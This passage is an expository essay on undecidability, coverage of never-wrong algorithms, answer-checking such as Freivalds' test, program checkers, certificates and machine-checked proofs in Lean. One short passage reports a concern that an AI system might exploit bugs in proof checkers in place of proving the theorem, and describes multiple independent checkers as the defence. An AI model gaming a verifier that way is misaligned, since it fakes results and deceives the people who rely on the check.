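If T returned "runs forever" on q, q would halt, and if T returned "halts", q would loop. Both answers would be wrong, and a tester is never wrong, so T gives neither. Then q either loops or waits forever for T to finish. It runs forever in both cases, so we know the answer that T fails to give.

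We can add this answer to T by defining T′, which returns "runs forever" on q and behaves like T on every other program. T′ is never wrong and answers one more program than T. But the same construction gives a program q′ that T′ can't answer, so no tester is best. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) points out that every tester leaves infinitely many programs unanswered, but that for any given program, some tester has the right answer stored in a table.

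The step from T to T′ relies on T never being wrong. Suppose T simulates a program while searching for a proof, from fixed axioms that include ordinary arithmetic, that the program runs forever. *Pointwise provable equality and the failure of composition* (2026) explains why such a T is never wrong if the axioms are consistent. When a program halts, its computation can be verified step by step in arithmetic, so a proof from the axioms that it runs forever would make the axioms inconsistent. For this T, the program q runs forever but the axioms don't prove it. A person who concludes that q runs forever has also assumed that the axioms are consistent.

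An algorithm could also automate this improvement by building q from T, then T′, then q′ and so on, and answering "runs forever" on every program in this list. But that algorithm is also a tester, so there is another program it leaves unanswered.

The set of programs that run forever is *productive*. A set P is productive if some algorithm takes any recogniser for a subset of P and returns a member of P that the recogniser misses. The entry *Creative set* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines a *creative* set as a semi-decidable set whose complement is productive.

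Proving that the simplest creative set is creative doesn't require the recursion theorem. Number all programs that take a number as input, and let K be the set of numbers e for which program e halts on input e. Suppose program e halts only on numbers outside K. If it halted on e, then e would be in K, contradicting the assumption. So program e doesn't halt on e, which means that the recogniser's own number is outside K and the recogniser misses it.

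*Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) describes creative sets as constructively undecidable. Every proposed decision method for an undecidable set fails on some input, and if the set is creative, an algorithm can find an input on which the method fails.

### One hard problem with two different coverages

An algorithm can leave infinitely many inputs unanswered even if they are only a tiny share of all inputs. The function described earlier is 1 at 2^k if program k halts and 0 at every other number. An algorithm for this function that returns "I don't know" on the powers of two from 2 upwards and 0 elsewhere is never wrong, and its coverage is 1.

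The coded problem can be as hard as we like. If we replace "program k halts" with "program k stops on every input", for which not even a limit flag exists, the same algorithm still has coverage 1. Jockusch and Schupp note that one algorithm of this kind, which contains no information about any of the coded problems, works for uncountably many of them.

They also show how to spread a problem out so that coverage 1 becomes impossible. Let R_k be the set of positive numbers that are divisible by 2^k but not by 2^(k+1). R₀ contains the odd numbers, R₁ contains 2, 6, 10 and so on, and R_k has density 2^(−k−1). Number the programs from 0, and let every number in R_k stand for the question of whether program k halts.

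A never-wrong algorithm with coverage 1 would have to answer at least one number in each R_k, since it would otherwise miss a fixed share of the inputs. To find out whether program k halts, we could run the algorithm on all members of R_k in parallel and wait for an answer. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. But a table with the answers for programs 0 to 9 covers 1 − 2^(−10) of the inputs, or more than 99.9%, and longer tables can bring the coverage as close to 1 as we like.

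Rybalov, in *Generically undecidable and hard problems*, calls this technique cloning because it turns each question into a large set of equivalent ones. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, apply the underlying method to the *word problem*, which asks whether two strings of symbols are equal under a given list of equations. For some finite lists, no never-wrong algorithm has coverage 1. In other cases, the hard inputs are rare. Jockusch and Schupp mention a group constructed by William Boone whose word problem is undecidable because some strings encode the steps of a Turing machine. These strings are so unusual that a fast never-wrong algorithm covers almost all the others.

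### Right almost everywhere

Logicians define "solvable on almost all inputs" in several ways. A function is *generically computable* if some never-wrong algorithm for it has coverage 1. It is *coarsely computable*, as defined earlier, if some approximator is wrong only on a set of density 0. Astor and colleagues add *effective dense computability*, which requires an algorithm that always halts, is never wrong, and returns "I don't know" only on a set of density 0.

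| | Runs forever | Returns "I don't know" | Gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | on density 0 at most | on density 0 at most | never |
| Coarse | never | never | on density 0 at most |
| Effective dense | never | on density 0 at most | never |

Jockusch and Schupp prove that neither generic nor coarse computability implies the other. To build a problem that is coarsely but not generically computable, they adapt a construction of Post. They number all recognisers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each e, they run recogniser e on all inputs in parallel and put the first number above e² that it accepts, if any, into a set A.

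Only recognisers 0 to e − 1 can contribute numbers below e², so A has at most e members there. For example, it has at most 1,000 members below a million. The approximator that always answers "not in A" is therefore right on at least 99.9% of the numbers below a million, and its error rate tends to zero as the range grows.

Any never-wrong algorithm has coverage 0. It can answer "in A" only on members of A, which have density 0. The inputs on which it answers "not in A" form a semi-decidable set outside A, and this set must be finite because every infinite semi-decidable set has a member in A. So although the approximator is right almost everywhere, any algorithm that never confirms a wrong answer can confirm only finitely many of the approximator's correct answers.

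For the opposite case, Jockusch and Schupp build a yes/no problem in stages and use the numbers in R_e to defeat program e. They hold back a finite block at the start of R_e and assign "yes" to later numbers one by one. If program e answers every number in the block, they give each unassigned number in the block the opposite of the program's answer. Then they hold back a new block, long enough that at least half of the numbers in R_e up to the end of the block are still unassigned.

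If program e answers every input, this happens again and again. For infinitely many n, the program is then wrong on at least half of the numbers in R_e up to n, so its errors don't have density 0. If program e gives no answer on some number, one finite block stays unassigned forever. A never-wrong algorithm can follow the construction and report each assignment. It misses only finitely many numbers in each R_e, so its coverage is 1.

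The proof shows that we cannot turn this algorithm into a good approximator by setting a time limit for each input and guessing "no" when time runs out, because for any computable time limit, too many answers arrive late.

A problem can even be generically and coarsely computable without being effectively densely computable. Jockusch and Schupp construct a semi-decidable set of density 1 that has no decidable subset of density 1. Its recogniser has coverage 1, and always answering "yes" is wrong only on a set of density 0. But an always-halting, never-wrong algorithm cannot have coverage 1, because the inputs on which it answered "yes" would form a decidable subset of density 1.

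In practice the difference is small. Astor and colleagues prove that for any never-wrong algorithm and any ε > 0, some never-wrong algorithm that always halts has coverage at most ε lower. The proof is simplest when the original algorithm has coverage 1. Then, for every n beyond some number N, it answers more than 99.9% of the inputs below n. We divide the inputs beyond N into blocks, each at least a thousand times longer than everything before it. Given an input x, we run the original algorithm on all inputs up to the end of x's block. We stop when it has answered more than 99.9% of the inputs below n for every n in the block, which always happens after finitely many steps. If it has answered x by then, we return that answer. Otherwise we return "I don't know".

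This gives a coverage of about 99.8% or more, since the current block and the previous one can each reduce it by up to 0.1% and the earlier ones have almost no effect. To reach coverage 1, we would have to raise the threshold from block to block, which requires knowing how far out the original algorithm reaches each level. For some problems, no algorithm can compute this.

"I don't know" answers can also carry information. In *Comparing Notions of Dense Computability on $\omega^{\omega}$ and $2^{\omega}$*, Gerdes (2025) uses the locations of these answers to encode facts that help a second algorithm. Wrong answers can't be used in the same way, because nothing marks them as wrong.

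### Machines that fall off the tape

The best-known positive result about the halting problem is in Hamkins and Miasnikov's *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. Their Turing machines read and write 0s and 1s on a tape with a left end and no right end. A machine starts at the left end, and if it tries to move left from there, it falls off and the computation stops. Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting, because the machine never reaches its halt state.

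A machine with n states has a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry specifies the next state (or "halt"), the symbol to write and the direction to move. There are 4(n + 1) possibilities for each entry, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines. Coverage here means the share of n-state machines that a tester answers, as n grows.

The tester runs the machine for at most n steps. If the machine halts or its head falls off the tape before it returns to an earlier state, the tester gives the answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". The tester is fast and never wrong, and its coverage tends to 1 as n grows.

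The reason is that a randomly chosen machine with many states almost certainly enters a new state at each of its first few steps. The table entry for a new state is independent of the earlier steps, so the machine moves left or right with equal probability. Its position is then a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off with probability 1. Half of all machines fall off at the first step, and another eighth at the third.

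Coverage rises slowly with the number of states. The random walk has about an 8% chance of still being on the tape after 100 steps and about a 1% chance after 6,400. A random machine with n states typically returns to an earlier state after roughly √n steps. By a rough calculation, the tester covers about 92% of machines with 10,000 states, but machines need tens of millions of states for coverage to reach 99%.

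The algorithm answers only for machines that do almost no computing. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that the same short simulation also settles other undecidable questions for almost all machines, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs. This works because a machine whose head falls off the tape after reading a few symbols will do the same on every longer input that starts with those symbols.

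The argument fails if the tape extends forever in both directions, because the machine can't fall off the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov give a simpler tester for these machines, which checks whether "halt" appears anywhere in the table. If it doesn't, the machine runs forever. The share of machines without "halt" in the table is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%. Hamkins and Miasnikov ask whether any tester can cover a majority. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) still describes the question of coverage 1 for two-way tapes as open.

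Myasnikov and Rybalov show that, even on a one-way tape, the share of machines that a never-wrong tester leaves unanswered can't fall exponentially with the number of states. Valmari explains that adding unreachable states to any machine produces many larger machines with the same behaviour. If a tester can't answer the original, it will have trouble with many of these copies.

State numbering also matters. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, proves that no never-wrong tester has coverage 1 for machines whose tables don't use high-numbered states near the beginning, whether the tape is one-way or two-way. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form, so the restriction excludes no computable function. But the random-walk argument depends on early jumps to unvisited states, and the restriction limits those jumps.

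### Programming languages where hard programs stay common

The computer scientist Nancy Lynch found in the 1970s that the result can depend on how programs are numbered. Valmari reports that some tester has coverage 1 under one of her numberings, while every tester that always halts has coverage 0 under another.

Valmari illustrates the first case with an invented language called SpaciousC++. A program in this language runs as ordinary C++ if its first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Anyone can write any C++ program in it by adding enough spaces. But almost all programs lack the spaces, so a tester that counts spaces has coverage 1. Syntax errors have a similar effect. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if we count texts that don't compile as programs that do nothing, almost every program is trivial.

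To rule out such tricks, Bienvenu and colleagues study *optimal* languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of characters longer than in any other language. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because it doubles the length of every program. For an optimal language with programs written in bits, they prove that every algorithm gives a wrong answer or none on at least some fixed positive share of the programs of length up to n, for all large n. The halting problem for such a language is therefore neither generically nor coarsely computable.

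The proof uses the number H of programs of length up to n that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all programs of length up to n in parallel until H of them have halted, since the others never will. They can then use the outputs to find a string that no program of length up to n produces. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, this procedure would give a program of length up to n that produces that string, which is impossible.

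Suppose an algorithm fails on at most 2^(n−d) of the programs. We wait until it has answered all but 2^(n−d) and count its "halts" answers. This count differs from H by at most 2 · 2^(n−d), so we can describe H by stating d and a correction of about n − d bits. If d is large, this description is too short, so d stays below some constant and the share of failures stays above a positive number. Bienvenu and colleagues extend the proof to algorithms that toss coins.

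This bound may depend on the algorithm, but in some languages a single bound applies to all never-wrong testers. This is true of a language if an algorithm can translate every program from any other language into it and add at most a constant number of characters. The proof, which goes back to Lynch, translates questions about a set of density 0, like A above, into halting questions. A never-wrong algorithm can answer at most a vanishing share of the questions about that set. Their translations make up a fixed share of all programs, so every never-wrong tester leaves almost all of that share unanswered.

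A small change in the programming language removes this common bound. Suppose each program has a recognisable end and any text may follow it. If the program can read this text as data, the bound applies. If it can't, Valmari shows that a tester can reach any coverage below 1 by looking up short programs in a table, because most long files consist of a short program followed by text that has no effect.

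Even then, no tester has coverage 1. We can change the program q so that it runs T on every copy of itself with different text at the end. q then halts if T returns "runs forever" on any copy and loops if T returns "halts". T can't answer on any of these copies, and they make up a fixed share of all long files. But this share may be tiny. If q has 1,000 characters and the alphabet has 100, the guaranteed share is only 100^(−1000). Valmari could not establish whether C++ programs have enough copies for arguments like this one to work. Adding comments or unused strings produces many copies, but perhaps not a fixed share of all programs of a given length.

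### Coverage after renumbering

These results depend on the encoding because, as we saw, listing the inputs in a different order can change a set's density. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (Astor, 2014) shows that if a never-wrong algorithm answers infinitely many inputs, reordering the inputs can raise its coverage to 1 without changing which questions it answers. As Post showed, the answered inputs contain an infinite decidable set, and we can choose one that leaves out infinitely many inputs. We assign the powers of two to the inputs outside this set and all other numbers to those inside it. The set then has density 1, so the algorithm has coverage 1.

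Renumbering the machines can also lower coverage. The tester for one-way tapes always halts, and it returns "I don't know" on infinitely many machines. If we assign the powers of two to the machines it answers and the other numbers to the rest, its coverage drops from 1 to 0.

Astor's remedy is *intrinsic density*, which a set has only if its density is the same under every computable renumbering. He uses it to propose four stricter versions of generic computability. None of them counts the halting problem, or any property covered by Rice's theorem, as solvable on almost all inputs. Miller (2019) motivates this work in *Intrinsic Smallness* by noting that, under the ordinary definitions, coding tricks make problems of every level of difficulty "almost computable".

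Renumbering the inputs changes a never-wrong algorithm's coverage but can't make its answers wrong. A coverage of 99.9% therefore means that unanswered inputs are rare in the chosen numbering. They may still be common among the inputs a user cares about, and the problem may be as hard as any other.

Astor and colleagues quote an early statement of this difficulty by the computer scientist Albert Meyer. No algorithm decides which sentences of first-order logic are valid, but Meyer hoped that one could decide a reasonable fraction of the "interesting" ones. To make the question precise, he dropped the word "interesting" and asked about the fraction of all sentences. The two questions have very different answers for the machines that fall off their tape, because a tester can cover almost all of them without answering for any program that someone wrote for a purpose.

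## Finite inputs and the cost of checking

The impossibility results so far all need infinitely many possible inputs, and no real machine has that many. A camera has a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels, and a language model accepts texts only up to a maximum length. On a finite set of inputs, every target is computable, because a program can store the correct answer to each input in a table. Boche and colleagues state this for classifiers on any bounded set of whole-number inputs. For any given approximator, a second table can then store one bit per input recording whether the approximator is wrong there, and this table is a two-sided flag.

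The objection also applies to the halting problem. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states, so a program that is still running after 2^m steps has repeated a state and will never stop.

This shows only that a flag exists. A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, so there are 2^1024 such images, or about 1.8 · 10^308. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, far too few to store one bit per image. For the halting problem, a program with 300 bits of memory can run for about 2 · 10^90 steps before halting.

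For most targets, no program much shorter than the table can replace it. There are 2^N yes/no functions on N inputs, but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are shorter than N − 10 bits. So fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. The targets people care about have patterns, and many have short programs, but a finite number of inputs doesn't guarantee that a short program exists.

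A short program can also be too slow to be useful. For example, a program can work out which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt if it contains the number H of them that do, which takes only about 1,000 bits to write down. It runs them all in parallel until H have halted, and the rest never will. But no computable function of the length limit bounds how long this takes, and no algorithm finds H for every length limit.

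Even with unlimited storage, someone would have to fill in the table. If the inputs are scans and the entries are diagnoses, that means correctly diagnosing every possible scan, and anyone who could do that would not need the approximator.

### Rounding a continuous problem

When the original inputs are real numbers, a finite table answers questions about their rounded versions. Boche and colleagues model this by replacing f(x) with

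f̂(x) = f(⌈x − 1/2⌉),

which is the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. (Halves round down.) They state that if f is not computable, then for every small enough tolerance no algorithm can decide where f̂ agrees with f.

The statement needs one more condition. Let f(x) be x rounded to the nearest whole number. This f is discontinuous, so it is not computable, but rounding its input first does not change its output. So f̂ equals f, and a flag that always returns "right" is correct.

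The result holds if f and f̂ differ at some computable number x₀. For any tolerance up to |f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)|, f̂ is wrong at x₀ and right at every whole number, so a two-sided flag would split the number line into two non-empty classes, which no algorithm can do. The proof also works when f is computable. For example, if f(x) = x and the tolerance is 0.1, a flag would have to separate 0.1 from the numbers just below it.

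Two tolerances with a gap between them solve the problem for f(x) = x, but not for some other functions. One example is the halting function with its values joined by straight lines. At n + 1/2, this f is the average of f(n) and f(n + 1), while f̂ is f(n). The error there is 0 if programs n and n + 1 both halt or both run forever, and 1/2 otherwise. With a flag that has tolerances 1/8 and 3/8, we could therefore determine, for each n, whether f(n) = f(n + 1). Starting from a single known value, we could then work out all the others and solve the halting problem.

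So a flag can be perfect for the rounded problem while nobody knows for which inputs the rounded problem matches the real one. This happened in the lasso test with the smallest values of δ, because rounding turned a problem with one correct answer into one with many.

### When a flag can cost less than a solution

With finitely many inputs, the useful question is whether checking an answer takes less time than finding it. For a yes/no question, the flipping argument limits how much time checking can save, because g and its two-sided flag together give a program for f. If g and the flag each take a second, computing f takes about two seconds. So if every program for f needs a century on some inputs, a perfect flag for a fast approximator also needs about a century on some inputs.

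With longer answers this limit disappears, because learning that an answer is wrong no longer reveals the right one. The standard example is multiplying two n by n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The entry in row i and column j of the product AB is the sum of n products, each multiplying a number in row i of A by the corresponding number in column j of B. Computing all n² entries this way takes n³ multiplications.

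Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check C without computing AB:

1. Toss n coins to choose a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and also Cr.
3. If A(Br) and Cr differ, return "wrong". Otherwise return "no error found".

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² steps, and the test does this three times. If C is correct, both results are ABr, so the test never flags a correct C.

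If C is wrong, the matrix D = C − AB has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is the sum of D_ij · r_j and terms that don't depend on r_j. Whatever the other coin flips give, at most one of the two equally likely values of r_j makes this sum zero, so the test misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose the program returns C with a 5 in place of the 3. The columns (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss the error, because their second entry is 0 and so multiplies the second column of C by 0. The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) catch it.

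Twenty trials, each with fresh coin flips, miss a wrong product with probability below one in a million. This is stronger than the average guarantees discussed at the start, which assumed that inputs come from a known distribution. Here the only randomness is in the coin flips, so the bound holds for every A, B and C, even a C chosen to fool the test, as long as it was chosen before the flips. The test does need exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when C is as accurate as rounding allows, so the test again needs a tolerance.

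### The price of multiplying

How much the test saves depends on how fast we can multiply matrices. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs about n^2.81 operations, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected that exponents arbitrarily close to 2 were possible. If they are, the factor saved by checking grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

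OpenAI released a proof on 24 November 2026 that the best exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) also reports that for every n from 2 upwards, a method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. One trial of Freivalds' test needs only n² multiplications, because the entries of r are zeros and ones and computing Br and Cr therefore takes only additions.

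| n | Multiplications, one entry at a time | Fewest possible is at least | Twenty trials of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 15,800 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 5 · 10^8 | 2 · 10^9 |
| 100,000,000 | 10^24 | 5 · 10^17 | 2 · 10^17 |

Once n exceeds 40⁴, or 2,560,000, twenty trials are certain to need fewer multiplications than any method for computing the product. In practice, they need fewer at much smaller n. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as we like, but calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. At n = 10,000, twenty trials need 500 times fewer multiplications than the entry-by-entry method.

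Solving a problem has rarely been proved to take more computation than checking an answer. For most problems where checking looks easier, including the satisfiability problem below, the difference is a conjecture.

### Program checkers and certificates

Blum and Kannan's program checker can do something a flag can't, which is to run the program under test on other inputs. A checker for a function f receives a program P and an input x and tosses coins. It has to meet two conditions:

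- If P is correct on every input, the checker returns "correct" with high probability.
- If P is wrong on x, the checker returns "buggy" with high probability.

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also require the checker's own work to take less time than running P, so that it can't just solve the problem again.

Their checkers can handle some yes/no questions. Take two networks G and H, each with points numbered from 1 to n and lines between some of the points. They are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose P returns "not isomorphic" for G and H. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, renumbers its points at random, and runs P on the result together with G. If P is always correct, it returns "isomorphic" exactly when the coin chose G. But if G and H are isomorphic, a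 random renumbering of G is indistinguishable from one of H, so P's output matches the coin only half the time, and twenty rounds will almost certainly expose the error.

If P returns "isomorphic", the checker uses P to search for a renumbering one point at a time, then verifies the renumbering directly. If the search fails, P's answers are inconsistent and the checker returns "buggy".

The flipping argument doesn't apply, because "buggy" may refer to an error in one of the other runs. We can still use the checker to abstain, by returning P's answer after "correct" and "I don't know" after "buggy". We then almost never give a wrong answer, and if P is correct everywhere, we answer every input.

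A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each answer that makes the answer easier to check. For example, suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds the numbers 4 and −5. We check that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. We don't have to know how the program found these numbers, or whether it works on any other input. In the two-food program, the price that proved no diet could be cheaper was a certificate of the same kind.

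### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. Such an assignment is a short certificate that the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the certificate is 1,000 bits long, and we can check it by evaluating the formula once.

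To show that the formula is unsatisfiable, we have to rule out all 2^1000 assignments. Solvers often do this with a chain of logical steps that a simple program can check, but the chain can be very long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

The required length of a certificate depends on its format. One family of formulas states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with n in *resolution*, the proof system behind most solvers. Richer proof systems that can express counting arguments have short refutations of them. No one knows whether some format has short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and most complexity theorists expect that none does.

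Semi-decidable sets, such as the set of halting programs, are defined by certificates. If we require the certificates to be short and the checker to be fast, meaning polynomial in the length of the input, we get the class NP. The analogy with the halting problem is close, with satisfiable formulas in place of halting programs and unsatisfiable ones in place of programs that run forever. An approximator that always answers "satisfiable" has short certificates for its correct answers, but probably not for its errors.

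The resemblance does not extend to Post's theorem. If both a set and its complement have short certificates, we can still search for the two kinds in parallel, but we may have to try exponentially many candidates. Suppose we ask whether a number N has a factor between 2 and k. Such a factor certifies "yes", and the complete list of N's prime factors certifies "no". Both certificates are easy to check, but RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding them.

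### Heuristics that admit failure and heuristics that don't

If no fast algorithm solves a problem on every input, one may still solve it on most. Complexity theorists distinguish two kinds of algorithm that do this. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) defines an *errorless heuristic* as a fast algorithm that always returns either the correct answer or "I don't know", and returns "I don't know" on a random input with probability at most some δ. Its coverage is therefore at least 1 − δ. An *error-prone heuristic* may instead return a wrong answer with probability up to δ, without flagging it.

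An *errorless heuristic scheme* takes δ as an extra input and runs in time polynomial in the input length and 1/δ, so it may take longer when δ is smaller. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a problem has such a scheme exactly when some algorithm always answers correctly and is fast on average. "Fast on average" means that the probability of running for more than t steps is at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some ε > 0.

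Given an algorithm that is fast on average, we stop it after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps and return "I don't know" if it hasn't finished, which happens with probability at most δ. Conversely, to turn such a scheme into an algorithm that is fast on average, we run it with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it answers. The k-th run fails with probability at most 2^(−k), which is small enough to offset the longer running times of later runs. Every input with positive probability eventually gets an answer, because the scheme can't fail on it once δ is smaller than that probability.

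Random formulas show how much easier it can be to have few errors than to have none. Build a formula with 100 variables by joining 1,000 clauses with "and". Each clause joins three randomly chosen variables, some of them negated at random, with "or". A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2^100 · (7/8)^1000 ≈ 10^(−28).

The program that always answers "unsatisfiable" is therefore wrong with probability at most about 10^(−28), without reading the formula. An errorless heuristic has to find a refutation for nearly every formula. A solver can do this for 100 variables. But Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most formulas as the number of variables grows, even with a large fixed number of clauses per variable. This is a finite counterpart of the set built from Post's construction,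 where an approximator was right almost everywhere but no algorithm could confirm more than finitely many of its correct answers.

We can turn any errorless heuristic into an error-prone one by guessing instead of returning "I don't know". To go from error-prone to errorless, we could try running a program checker on the heuristic's answer and abstaining when the checker returns "buggy". But the checker also runs the heuristic on other inputs, which may be the ones where it does badly. Nobody knows whether satisfiability has a program checker, either. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Santhanam showed that for NP problems, one natural kind of conversion exists exactly when a suitable average-case checker does.

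Results about errorless heuristics don't automatically carry over to error-prone ones, or vice versa. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) uses separate classes for problems with each kind of heuristic. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) concerns the shortest randomised program that prints a given string within a time limit. Earlier work had shown that an errorless algorithm that computes this program's length quickly, on average over strings, can be turned into one that finds the program itself. The proof did not extend to error-prone algorithms, so the 2024 paper proves a new theorem to cover them.

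### Searching for proofs

A *proof checker* is a program that receives a formal statement and a proposed proof, always halts, and accepts only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules. With a proof checker, we can build an algorithm for mathematical questions that is never wrong if the axioms are true. It goes through all possible texts in order of length and stops when it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation. But the search may never end. By Kurt Gödel's theorem, if the axioms are consistent, include arithmetic, and can be listed by an algorithm, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

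This blind search is hopeless in practice, because 100 symbols can form 10^200 texts of only 100 characters. A learned model can do much better by proposing likely proofs, and it doesn't need to be reliable because the checker rejects any faulty proposal. The model's mistakes waste time but can't lead to a wrong answer, whereas a subtle error in a text written for people might go unnoticed.

The largest demonstration so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. The zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs.

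Checking the proof took about a day, less time than anyone would need to read it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's *kernel*, the small program that verifies each step. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Neither kernel found an error. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

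Checking a proof on this scale takes less computation than finding it, but the amount is still large. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

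### What the checker leaves open

A proof checker is itself a program and may contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that as AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026, people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some feared that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

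None of these programs can determine whether the formal statement matches the question we meant to ask. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. We would notice this mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds two assumptions that contradict each other, the theorem has a valid proof of a few lines but applies to nothing, because no case satisfies both assumptions.

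A valid proof may also prove less than its readers expect. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it released in autumn 2026. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper, which proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary. Maier notes a smaller difference for matrix multiplication. The Lean theorem gives the exponent 9/4 for programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division and includes the bound n^(9/4)/2. Allowing division hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite fields.

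Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described this statement the year before, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it, so people had to check only a few lines and the definitions they use, rather than 17 million lines.

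Other statements depend on much longer definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, the definitions needed to state its main theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepts the proof, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

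Mathematicians can at least write down such a statement, but no one has formally defined the correct diagnosis for a scan, so a proof checker would have nothing to compare the approximator's answer with.

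## Flags learned from examples

A hospital may have thousands of scans with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. Such pairs of an input x and its correct answer f(x) are called *labelled examples*, and they may be all we know about the target function f. By themselves, they give no information about f on other inputs. If the answers are yes or no, then for any new input, one function that fits all the examples gives "yes" and another gives "no". A flag learned from examples therefore needs an assumption about f, about where new inputs come from, or both.

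### Answering when all consistent hypotheses agree

Suppose we know that f belongs to some class of functions, called *hypotheses*. For instance, we may know that a disease is present exactly when the level of some protein reaches a threshold, without knowing the threshold. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it gives the correct answer on every example. The *agreement rule* answers a new input if all consistent hypotheses agree on it, and returns "I don't know" otherwise.

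The rule is never wrong if f lies in the class and the examples have correct labels. f is then consistent with the examples, so it is one of the hypotheses that have to agree. If they all give the same answer at x, that answer is f(x). The proof doesn't depend on where the examples or x came from, so the guarantee holds even for inputs that an adversary picks.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, use the rule to learn complicated definitions piece by piece. One example is a simplified definition of a dependent in US tax law. A teacher first labels people by simple parts of the definition, such as "under 19 or in college", and later by combinations of earlier parts. For each part, the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples. To learn a later part, it uses only examples on which the formulas within each earlier list all agree,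 so the values it builds on are always correct. With enough examples, the final program almost certainly returns "I don't know" for only a small share of people.

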